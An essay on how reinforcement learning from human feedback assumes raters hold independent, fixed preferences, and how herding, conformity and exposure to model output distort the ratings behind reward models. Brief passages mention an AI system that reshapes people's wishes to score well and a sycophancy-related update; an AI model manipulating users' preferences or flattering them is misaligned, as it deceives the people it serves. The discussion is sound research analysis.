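# Learning from human feedback when raters' preferences are socially formed

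## How does a model learn from human ratings, and what does that assume about the raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. RLHF is now a common stage in training chatbots. Developers rely on it most where they have no correct answer to check against, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem.

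A rater is anyone whose judgement of AI output is used in training, whether a hired annotator, a user, or a voter on a public site. The usual method treats each rating as a noisy measurement of the rater's own preference. But people also judge by what they think others prefer and by the AI output they have already seen. To the extent that they do, a model trained on their ratings learns something other than their own preferences.

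### One comparison, from rating to trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which an annotator compares two answers that name the capital of France. Answer A names Paris and adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Answer B is the single word "Paris". The annotator prefers the longer answer, A.

The training record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason for choosing. Some rating forms ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce these ratings to which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

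From many thousands of such records the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, so that any answer to any question gets a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding five to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

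Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about Paris and 55 choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For this pair alone, that happens when the formula gives a 0.55 probability of choosing A, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. A split of 75 to 25 gives a gap of about 1.1, and an even split gives zero. In practice, a pair may have only one rating, and the reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs. A gap of 0.2 could mean that all 100 raters are close to indifferent, or that 55 firmly prefer detail and 45 firmly prefer brevity.

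The model that writes the answers is called the policy. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text resembling what it learned from. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the best possible policy under this objective. It follows from the formula that the policy's odds of producing A over B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where r is the reward model's score.

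With β at 1, the 55–45 split multiplies the odds of A by 1.2, which is the raters' own ratio. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 7. If some influence then raises A's share from 55% to 60%, the score gap doubles to 0.4 and, with β still at 0.1, the multiplier rises from about 7 to about 58. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a small majority among raters can still produce a strong preference in the model's behaviour.

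Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation rearranges the same relation so that the score gap equals β times the change in the policy's log-odds of producing A over B, relative to the starting model. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets a developer train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Where the ratings come from

Hired annotators are the classic source of ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs for comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues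 write that this aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

Users supply ratings too. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the reward signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The model predicts the chance that a single answer will get a heart, so it doesn't need paired comparisons. To train the policy, the team used it alongside a Bradley–Terry model fitted to annotators' choices and a third model for safety.

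The third source is public voting. Arena is a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, and shares data with model providers. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site in its earlier years, offered providers early access to votes on their own models' answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on human writing instead. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, labelled the answer with more net votes as preferred, and used the resulting model in the RLHF pipeline of Alibaba's Qwen team. Each of these labels combines the votes of many people, who could see the running score when they voted.

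Developers also use language models, called LLM judges, to rate answers in place of people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown.

### What the method takes for granted

Fitting a score to ratings assumes that raters already have preferences for the score to measure. Rafailov and colleagues write that preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model", a hidden scoring function that exists before anyone asks. For the Paris pair, this means that a rater already has a view, however faint, on how much detail such a question deserves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this assumption is reasonable. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that last, and use a form that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between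 a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. Judgements of political neutrality or emotional support often do not, and a rater may then form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which can include a guess about what most people would say.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection, that hired raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report their personal tastes. If that is right, the reward model learns an approximation of the standard, and social influence does harm when it leads raters to misread the standard in the same way. I think this is compatible with the worry about social influence, but the influence would distort raters' understanding of the standard instead of their tastes.

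Training also assumes that ratings are independent. It adds up one term per comparison, as though each rating depended only on the two answers being compared. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Such errors would turn a true 55% into a recorded 54.5%, which narrows the majority but never reverses it. They also average out. With 100 independent ratings, the typical sampling error is about five percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. But a belief that all the raters share, such as "people like long answers", pushes every rating in the same direction, and adding more raters does not reduce its effect.

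Ouyang and colleagues noticed that comparisons from the same ranking task are strongly correlated, and they grouped them in training to keep the reward model from overfitting. The formula still doesn't account for dependence between raters. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, add that a rater's preferences can shift over a long run of examples, but training treats those examples as independent. They also cite a minority view in economics, which they trace to Albert Hirschman, that people have preferences about each other's preferences, so no one's preferences can be measured apart from their social relations.

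Finally, the method assumes that raters' preferences are the same before and after the model's release. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques use a single, static reward function. They propose a formalism in which the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The assumption of fixed preferences is already doubtful in ordinary practice. Developers want comparisons of answers from the current family of models, so they collect ratings in rounds; Lambert mentions 14 stages for Meta's Llama 2. An annotator who stays for the later rounds has read a great deal of one model family's prose, which may have changed what they prefer.

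*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that reshapes people's wishes to suit itself can score as well as one that respects them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system closely aligned with people's past preferences becomes steadily less aligned as the world around them changes. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* grants, it is reasonable to assume static and asocial preferences for narrow uses in which interactions are short and separable from their social setting.

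### Private judgement and reported preference

A rater's private judgement is the one they would give with no information about what others chose. Their reported preference is the label recorded in the data, and it is the only one of the two available to RLHF.

The social term is the part of a rating that depends on what the rater believes other people prefer. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it would add to the score gap. Hiding other people's choices may not remove it, because a rater working alone can still have beliefs about what most people like. Developers also want some of it. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT contractors to infer what the writer of each question intended, and looked for people sensitive to the preferences of different groups. A rater who likes brevity but picks the longer answer about Paris, because the question seems to come from a child doing homework, is doing the job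 properly. A rater who picks it because the other raters probably will is not, but the recorded choice is the same.

### Four ways a rating becomes social

Suppose a rater can see that most earlier raters chose the longer answer, which says that Paris became the capital in 987. A rater who doesn't know whether the date is right may reasonably take their choice as evidence that it is. This may improve the rater's own belief, but the copied choice enters the data as if it were new information. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so a thousand ratings may contain little more information than the first few. The remedy is to collect each rating before the rater learns of the others, and combine them afterwards. Giving raters a way to look up the date would also help, because they would rely less on each other's choices.

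Another rater thinks the date is padding but still marks the longer answer to avoid standing out. Psychologists call this compliance, where a person changes only what they report, as distinct from internalisation, where the person comes to hold the group's view. Hiding earlier votes is at most a partial solution, because a rater can still learn what the group prefers from the instructions or a chat room. This rater needs anonymity, so that no colleague or supervisor can trace the rating. Anonymity would not help the rater who copied because the crowd might know better.

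Raters with no wish to belong may still give the majority's label if they are paid to match others. Suppose a vendor pays a rater only when the rating matches that of one other rater, picked at random. A rater who expects 70% of the others to choose the longer answer would expect a 70% chance of being paid for choosing it and a 30% chance for choosing the shorter one. Keeping ratings secret doesn't remove this incentive, because the rater only needs to guess what the majority will choose, so the payment rule has to change. Flat pay removes the reward for agreeing, but also any reward for taking care. Peer prediction tries to reward care without rewarding agreement. It pays raters based on a statistical comparison of their reports with other raters' reports, without known right answers, and aims to make honesty the best-paid strategy.

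Exposure to a model's answers changes ratings more slowly. After months of reading long answers, a rater may come to like them, and will then choose the longer one even when rating alone, anonymously and on flat pay. The rater is honestly reporting a private judgement, but that judgement has changed. To detect this, a developer needs earlier ratings of the same pairs, or raters who have seen little of the model's output. The developer must still decide how to respond, because some changes of taste are learning and others are closer to habit. Carroll and colleagues show that when a person's earlier and later preferences favour different behaviour, there may be no policy that is best by both. The developer then has to decide which preferences should count, and no method of collecting ratings can settle that.

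## Can votes used as training labels reflect earlier votes more than quality?

Votes on public forums are the training labels most open to copying, because voters on Reddit or StackExchange can usually see the running score. Herding is when ratings move toward earlier ratings, whatever the reason. A clearly better answer usually wins anyway, but when two answers are close in quality, a few early votes can decide which one the training data records as better.

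### How sensible copying produces a wrong majority

People can herd even when they all want the right answer, reason correctly from what they can see and have no wish to fit in. Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper the same year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory that grew from the two papers.

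Suppose two answers give different years for when Paris became the capital of France, and exactly one is right. People vote one at a time. Each voter has a vague memory with a 70% chance of favouring the right answer, and can see the earlier votes but not the memories behind them.

The first voter votes from memory, so the second voter can tell from that vote what the first one remembered. If the second voter remembers the same thing, they vote the same way. If not, the two memories cancel out, and we can suppose that the second voter follows their own.

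The third voter may see two votes for the same answer, A, both based on memories of A. If the third voter remembers B, the memories are two to one for A, and Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is 0.7. So the third voter chooses A despite remembering B. The fourth voter knows that the third would have chosen A either way, so they learn nothing from that vote and face the same decision, as does every later voter.

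If the first two voters split, their votes cancel and the next two start over. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one answer is two votes ahead. In each pair of votes, both are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. The cascade favors the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. After ten votes, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.42^5, or about 1%.

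If 101 people voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong about 13 times in a million. In a cascade of 101 votes, or of 10,000, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, which is about as often as the majority of five people voting independently.

The exact chance of a wrong cascade depends on how people vote when the evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, they toss a coin. Later voters then learn less from the second vote than they would if the second voter had followed their own memory, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%.

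Extra information can also make the outcome worse. Suppose a public hint, only slightly more reliable than one person's memory, appears before anyone votes. Every voter should follow the hint, so the crowd is wrong about 30% of the time instead of 16%. On StackExchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. An early acceptance might work like such a hint if voters treat it as better evidence than their own reading.

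Cascades are both unreliable and fragile because even a long run of votes rests on a two-vote lead. A voter who understands this will stop following the earlier votes when given modestly better evidence. One comment linking to a good history of Paris could be enough. If voters could see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices, the crowd would eventually settle on the right answer.

In Banerjee's version, people choose from a continuous range of options, and only one is rewarded. Some people have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, and they cannot tell which. Copying an earlier choice gives them some chance of being right, while choosing something slightly different gives almost none, so people can keep copying an early mistake. When near misses earn partial credit and people can adjust their choices finely, each choice usually still reveals a little of what the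 person knows, and no cascade forms. Voters can't make such fine adjustments with an upvote button.

Unlike in these models, visitors to real forums usually see a vote total instead of the order of the votes, most of them don't vote at all, and many questions have no single right answer. Experiments are needed to show how often cascades form under these conditions.

### Cascades in the laboratory

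*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reproduced the basic model with two urns. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of the urns, then publicly guessed which urn it came from, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses leaned one way.

Each sequence had only six guesses, and each draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. The participants didn't follow the theory completely. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues) reports that participants whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. A sequence of six gives little opportunity to see what happens after someone does this.

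Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 guesses, paying $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. The theory predicts that nearly every sequence will end in a cascade that never breaks. This happened in 17 of 206 sequences with 20 participants and 8 of 116 with 40. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, typically three or more times in a sequence.

In 84% of breaks, the person's own draw contradicted the cascade, so later participants could learn something useful from the break. Wrong cascades that broke were followed by a cascade on the correct urn more than 21% of the time, while correct cascades that broke were followed by one on the wrong urn less than 6% of the time. Cascades therefore tended to move toward the correct urn, but slowly, because most of the wrong ones that broke re-formed on the same urn.

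The team explained the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, more often when less is at stake, and everyone takes this into account. Every choice then carries some information, and public belief converges on the truth in the long run. This is an objection to the 1992 theory, and it suggests that thousands of votes on an answer are more reliable than the 16% figure implies.

Few answers get thousands of votes, though. Wang and colleagues found that most StackExchange replies have fewer than ten upvotes and many have none. Forum voters also have less reason than the laboratory participants to rely on their own judgement, because nobody pays them for being right.

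### What visible scores do outside the laboratory

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how far a song's popularity depends on chance. They used Music Lab, a website where more than 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of several separate copies of the site and could also see how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. Every copy offered the same songs and began with no downloads, so quality could not explain why a song did well in one and badly in another.

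Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the correlation between song rankings in the separate copies as very low, though positive. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. If forum votes behave the same way, labels that separate an excellent answer from a poor one are fairly reliable, but labels that rank two decent answers may reflect chance early votes more than quality.

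Music Lab varied whether people could see how popular songs were, while Muchnik et al. (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, changed the scores themselves. On a social news site, they randomly gave some comments an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. Without random assignment, a high-scoring comment might get more upvotes because it is good rather than because voters saw its score.

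The planted upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would otherwise have upvoted a comment, about 6.6% would do so after the planted vote. The effect varied with the topic and with whether the voter and commenter were friends or enemies, which the site let users declare.

Planted downvotes had no comparable lasting effect. Taylor, a co-author of the experiment, explains in the summary *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people corrected the downvote and others followed it. The two responses cancelled out in the final scores.

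An upvoted comment could also get a higher score by attracting people who like to upvote. Taylor reports little evidence of this. The planted votes drew attention and led to more voting, but they also changed what share of the same groups' votes were upvotes. The team concluded that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect. This leaves open whether people really liked the comment more or only voted as though they did.

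Later evidence from Reddit complicates the finding that the effect of downvotes disappears. In a randomised experiment there, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger (2017) found that a planted upvote raised the final scores of posts but not of comments, while a planted downvote lowered both. Visible scores influenced voting on both sites, but the dominant direction differed. The 25% figure is therefore an estimate for one site and may not hold on other forums.

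A 25% rise is enough to reverse many training labels. Suppose comment A would have finished with 10 points and the slightly better comment B with 11. If a stray early upvote raises A's score by the average 25%, A finishes with 12.5 points and is labeled the better comment, and the training data doesn't record that one vote decided the label.

Whether such reversals matter depends on who votes early. If early votes are unrelated to the text, the reversals go both ways and mostly add noise. Herding creates a lasting bias when early voters' tastes differ from everyone else's, because it gives those tastes extra weight. Suppose that 60% of visitors in the first few minutes prefer a short answer, while 70% of later visitors would privately prefer a thorough one. If, once one answer is two votes ahead, everyone else votes for it, the short answer wins about 69% of the time. If many people voted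 independently, most of them later visitors, the short answer would almost always lose.

### How Reddit scores become training labels

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky handled these problems carefully when they built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset. They took questions from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and paired the comments that people wrote in reply. In each of the 385,563 pairs, the label marks the comment with the higher score as preferred. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. The team intended the labels for training reward models.

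A raw comparison of scores would favour the earlier comment, since it had longer to collect votes. The team therefore kept a pair only when the higher-scoring comment was posted later than the other or at the same time. One passage in the dataset's documentation reverses this rule, describing the preferred comment as the one written no later than the other, and *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) repeats that wording. The data field is defined as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, and it is never negative, which confirms that the preferred comment was never the earlier one.

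The rule controls for time on display. The earlier comment was visible whenever the later one was, and also before the later one was posted, so extra time cannot explain why the later comment has the higher score.

This filter does not remove the effect of herding. Suppose two equally good comments are posted, one at noon and one at two o'clock. The first few readers of the later comment happen to like it, the next readers see its high score and upvote more readily, and by evening it leads by 14 to 10. The dataset labels it the better comment. If early luck had put the earlier comment ahead instead, the rule would have excluded the pair. Among pairs of equally good comments, the rule keeps those in which the later one pulled ahead, and an early run of upvotes is one of the main ways that happens.

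Comments also need a score of at least 2 to enter the dataset, even as the lower-scored comment in a pair, so early downvotes can keep a comment out entirely. If Glenski and Weninger's result for Reddit comments holds in these communities, some good comments are missing for this reason.

The Stanford team warned that herding may have made the labels differ from what independent votes would have produced. Reddit scores are public, and the team cited the experiment by Muchnik and his co-authors as evidence that a high score attracts more upvotes. It added that a model trained on the dataset may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing scores, or vote after discussing the answers. Hired annotators often work in the first of these settings, rating AI answers alone.

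The Stanford team suggests training on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other, and reports that this improved accuracy in one cooking community. It should also remove many labels decided by a single early vote, because a 25% rise cannot by itself reverse a two-to-one lead. But 25% is an average, and Music Lab shows that influence can build large leads too. The accuracy test can't distinguish those leads from ones that reflect quality, because it measures how well the model predicts Reddit votes, whether or not herding produced them.

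Wang and colleagues provide a better test because they trained on StackExchange votes and measured performance on other tasks. They sorted pairs by the gap in net votes and trained a model on each group. The model trained on gaps of one or two votes scored 79.9% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, while the model trained on gaps of 11 or more scored 85.2%. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors, the model trained on the smallest gaps did better, scoring 75.2% compared with 71.1% for the largest. Scores differed little on the other tests. The team concluded that the size of the gap does not affect performance.

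This result is consistent with copying, which would inflate large leads with votes that add little evidence. Traffic could also produce it, because every answer to a popular question collects more votes, which widens the gaps between answers. Either way, a lead of 50 votes does not seem to be much better evidence than a lead of five.

Length alone partly predicts these labels. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a small language model could learn about which answer was preferred from the difference in length. For the Reddit pairs it was 0.066 bits, compared with 0.117 bits from the full text. One bit would settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For a dataset in which crowdworkers rated AI answers for helpfulness, length gave 0.037 bits. Herding might explain part of the gap between the datasets, if early voters favour long comments and others follow. But the datasets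 also differ in who wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of herding.

When votes favour longer comments, a model trained on them also writes longer answers. Zhang and colleagues removed the Reddit pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, then trained a language model on the rest with direct preference optimisation. Its average answer fell from 108.8 words to 56.6, while its accuracy at predicting the preferred comment hardly changed. Filtering worked because length can be measured from the text, but detecting an early run of upvotes would require the history of each comment's score.

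### Public votes as labels in 2025 and 2026

Developers have used forum votes as training labels since at least 2021, when Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models on them before turning to smaller sets of human ratings. In 2025, Wang and colleagues assembled 15 million StackExchange pairs, about 40 times as many as the Stanford dataset contains.

Wang and colleagues also use a looser rule for making pairs. They count the asker's acceptance as one more upvote and set no condition on which answer came first. An older answer can therefore win because it was displayed for longer, and herding can then add to its lead.

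Models trained on votes are still useful, which is the best evidence that votes reflect more than earlier votes. In a comparison using 800,000 pairs from each site, the model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Guessing would score about 50%. Training on the full 15 million pairs made the larger models steadily better at detecting errors and recognising correct answers. Adding the vote-trained model to Qwen's RLHF pipeline improved most of the company's internal scores, including those for code and creative writing.

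The same training brought no steady improvement on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because larger versions of their model gave less weight to length, while some of the raters behind those tests favoured longer answers. The cascade theory suggests another reason to expect votes to work best on factual questions. A voter who can run the code or check the proof has strong evidence of their own, and so has less need to rely on the score than a voter judging tone, who has little to check.

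The team also tried cleaning the data by removing pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the vote. This helped on every test for Quora but much less for StackExchange, which suggests that StackExchange votes were cleaner to begin with. However, this filter is a weak check for herding, because if the reward model gives high scores to the same kinds of answers that early voters liked, the filter will keep the labels that their taste produced.

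Researchers were still training models on public votes in late 2026. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on StackExchange answers, Reddit jokes and Reddit short stories. They trained models to predict which texts people had favoured, and searched for signals that predict votes without reflecting quality, such as the time of day a text was posted.

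In 79% of comparisons between short stories, a model gave the higher rank to the story that voters had favoured. Correcting for about 70 misleading signals lowered this to about 74%. Without the correction, a reward model trained on the votes could learn to reward those signals. The correction works only for factors that a researcher can identify and measure, which excludes most early luck.

Spangher and colleagues also found that community votes were harder to explain with written criteria than expert judges' choices, and that the unexplained part tended to grow with the number of people judging. They relate this to knowledge that a community shares but cannot put into words. Herding could also contribute, if early voters respond to a feature of the writing that nobody would list as a merit and later voters follow them. The distinction matters for training because a developer would want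 a reward model to learn a community's unspoken standards, but not the habits of whoever voted first.

Public votes can be collected without showing voters a score. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 votes from Arena, where visitors compare two answers without seeing how others voted on them, so the kind of cascade that forms under a Reddit post cannot start. Arena votes have other faults, and the team also had 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results.

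Their remedy was to learn a weight for each vote, so that a reward model trained on the weighted votes performs well on a small, trusted set of comparisons. With a trusted set of mathematics, science and coding questions, this reduced the model's error measure on new questions by 15% compared with treating all votes equally. A developer could apply the same method to forum votes, and it might learn to give less weight to the kinds of pairs in which herding is common. But the trusted comparisons would have to come from people who had not seen the scores, or the method would learn to give more weight to votes that agree with the herd.

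## Does seeing other people's opinions change what people like, or only what they report?

How a developer can repair socially influenced ratings depends on whether the influence changed raters' tastes or only their reports. Suppose a rater would privately give a poem 5 out of 8, learns that other people gave it 7 on average, and reports a 6. If only the report changed (compliance), a second rating made in private, with the group's score hidden, recovers the 5. If the rater's taste changed too (internalisation), the private rating is also a 6, and the earlier judgement is lost unless someone recorded it before the rater saw the group's score.

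### Conformity about facts

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested how people respond when everyone else in a group contradicts what they can see. A participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other members followed a script, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with 36.8% of the wrong answers, according to the British Psychological Society. A quarter of them never did, and 5% always did.

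People who judge these lines without a group make almost no mistakes, so probably few participants came to see the wrong line as the right one. Asch also ran a version in which the participant wrote the answer down, unseen by the group. Knowt's *Asch*, a set of study notes on the monograph, gives an error rate of 12.5% for that version, which suggests that about two-thirds of the conformity depended on answering in public. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants had a financial incentive.

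Small children show the same difference between what they say and what they believe. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, describe an experiment in which preschoolers followed a wrong majority 31.5% of the time when they answered aloud, but 9.3% of the time when they pointed in private. In another, children repeated the adults' wrong choice of the longest line, but relied on their own perception when they then needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

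The largest review of Asch's method gives less support to this account. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments with 4,627 participants, who erred on 29% of trials on average. Bond and Smith expected less conformity when the group would not learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference. However, only 14 of the experiments hid the answer, and they differed from the rest in other ways. In a later analysis of 125 experiments, *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) found that the effect of a larger majority depended on whether answers were public and whether the majority was in the same room. Bond argues that fear of disapproval matters most when people answer publicly and face to face, and that people who answer privately and at a distance are more likely to use the group as a source of information.

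Hired annotators mostly work privately and remotely, so if they conform, it may be less because they fear disapproval than because they treat other people's choices as evidence. Treating those choices as evidence could change what they believe.

### How researchers test matters of taste

There is no objective measure of how attractive a face is, so researchers compare a person's rating with the same person's earlier one. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) used a now-common design in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*. Chinese college students rated 280 photographs of women's faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, they saw a number that was supposedly the average given by 200 other students. It matched the participant's own rating a quarter of the time, and otherwise it was one, two or three points higher or lower. The students later came back and rated the same faces again.

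If participants' second ratings move toward the group's rating when it is no longer on the screen, the wish to fit in at that moment cannot fully explain the change. Researchers therefore often treat a lasting change as a sign of internalisation. But participants might also remember the group's rating and take it for the correct answer, or still want to look normal to the experimenter.

*Do we advise as one likes?* tested the influence of the audience directly. Participants giving advice shifted their judgements toward the opinions of the people they were advising. In the next session, those who advised someone new were less likely to keep the shifted judgements than those who advised the same person again, so at least part of the shift had been made to suit the listener. A study in which the same experimenter collects both ratings cannot detect this effect, because the audience stays the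 same.

### Apparent conformity with no group to conform to

In this design, regression to the mean can also look like social influence. People's ratings vary, and an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose someone would give a face a 6 on average but gives it an 8 today. On an eight-point scale, the group's rating can't be higher than 8, so the computer will probably show a lower number. Half an hour later the person gives the face a 6, as they would have anyway, and the analysis counts this as a move toward the group.

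Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed how much apparent conformity regression to the mean can produce. They had 13 students rate 280 faces and told them that the group's rating of each face would appear inside a black box, where they could not see it. The computer assigned the group ratings in the usual way but never displayed them. When the students rated the faces again 30 minutes later, the standard analysis found highly significant conformity to the hidden ratings.

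The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, and also when they included the first rating in the statistical model. Before that second correction, each point of difference between the group's hidden rating and the student's own was associated with a change of 0.082 points, compared with 0.005 afterwards. The uncorrected figure implies a gap of about a third of a point between faces that the group supposedly rated two points higher and those it supposedly rated two points lower, which is as large as some of the effects that researchers have reported as real.

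The experiment shows that a conformity study must guard against regression to the mean before its result counts as evidence. It doesn't show that conformity of taste is an illusion, since the students had nothing to conform to. Besides the two corrections above, Yu and Chen recommend a control group that sees no ratings.

### How long the change lasts

The effect of seeing a group's ratings is still present after half an hour, even when the analysis guards against regression to the mean. In *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority* (Gorin, Klucharev and colleagues, 2021), about 20 people rated how trustworthy faces looked, saw a group rating, and rated the faces again 30 minutes later. They moved toward the group in 46% of trials and away from it in 26%. Regression to the mean could account for some of that difference, so the team repeated the analysis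 using only faces first rated 4 or 5, which left room for the group rating to be higher or lower. The effect was much weaker statistically, partly because there were fewer faces to compare, but it remained significant.

Gorin and colleagues also recorded the participants' brain activity during the second round. Within half a second of a face appearing, their brains responded more strongly if the group had earlier disagreed with them about it. The team suggests that part of this response may reflect internalisation. But if the participants now found some faces more trustworthy and others less, one might expect the response to depend on whether the group had rated the face higher or lower than they had, and it did not. They may simply have remembered the disagreement.

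Sun and Yu found an effect after one day in 37 six-year-olds. Ratings rose by 0.22 points for faces that other children had supposedly rated higher and fell by 0.09 for faces they had supposedly rated lower. Across all the faces, this difference of about 0.3 points fell just short of statistical significance, and it is about the size of the false effect in Yu and Chen's experiment. The difference was clear among faces with middling first ratings, where regression to the mean is less of a problem. In a separate experiment with a 30-minute delay, 20 six-year-olds conformed and 21 five-year-olds did not. Sun and Yu conclude that six-year-olds change their private opinions, but the children gave their ratings to an adult experimenter, so not entirely in private.

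The strongest evidence of a change lasting several days concerns food. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, Templeton, Stanton and Zaki (2016) randomly divided 120 Stanford students into three groups of 40. Each student rated pictures of 180 foods from 1 to 8. One group saw false average ratings suggesting that other students loved healthy food and disliked unhealthy food, another saw the reverse, and the control group saw no averages.

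Three days later, students who had seen the healthy norm rated unhealthy foods at 3.95 on average, compared with 4.60 in the control group. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this difference, because it would affect all three groups. The study has no ratings from before the norm appeared, so the comparison assumes the groups were alike at the start. The healthy-norm group had a lower average body mass index, but body mass index did not predict any of the results.

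The healthy norm worked better than the unhealthy one. During the first session, students who saw the unhealthy norm rated healthy foods lower than the control group did (4.83 compared with 5.24). Ten minutes later, with no averages on display, the groups' ratings of healthy foods no longer differed significantly. The unhealthy norm also produced no lasting liking for unhealthy foods. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the healthy norm matched the students' existing belief that they ought to prefer healthy food, while the unhealthy norm conflicted with it.

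The amounts the students ate are harder to interpret. On the way out of the first session, each could take M&Ms from a jar while the experimenter looked away. The healthy-norm group took 4.9 grams on average, the unhealthy-norm group 5.8 and the control group 4.2, and the differences were not significant. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have changed only their stated preferences. But the amounts varied so much from person to person that the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three grams, about half of what a typical student took.

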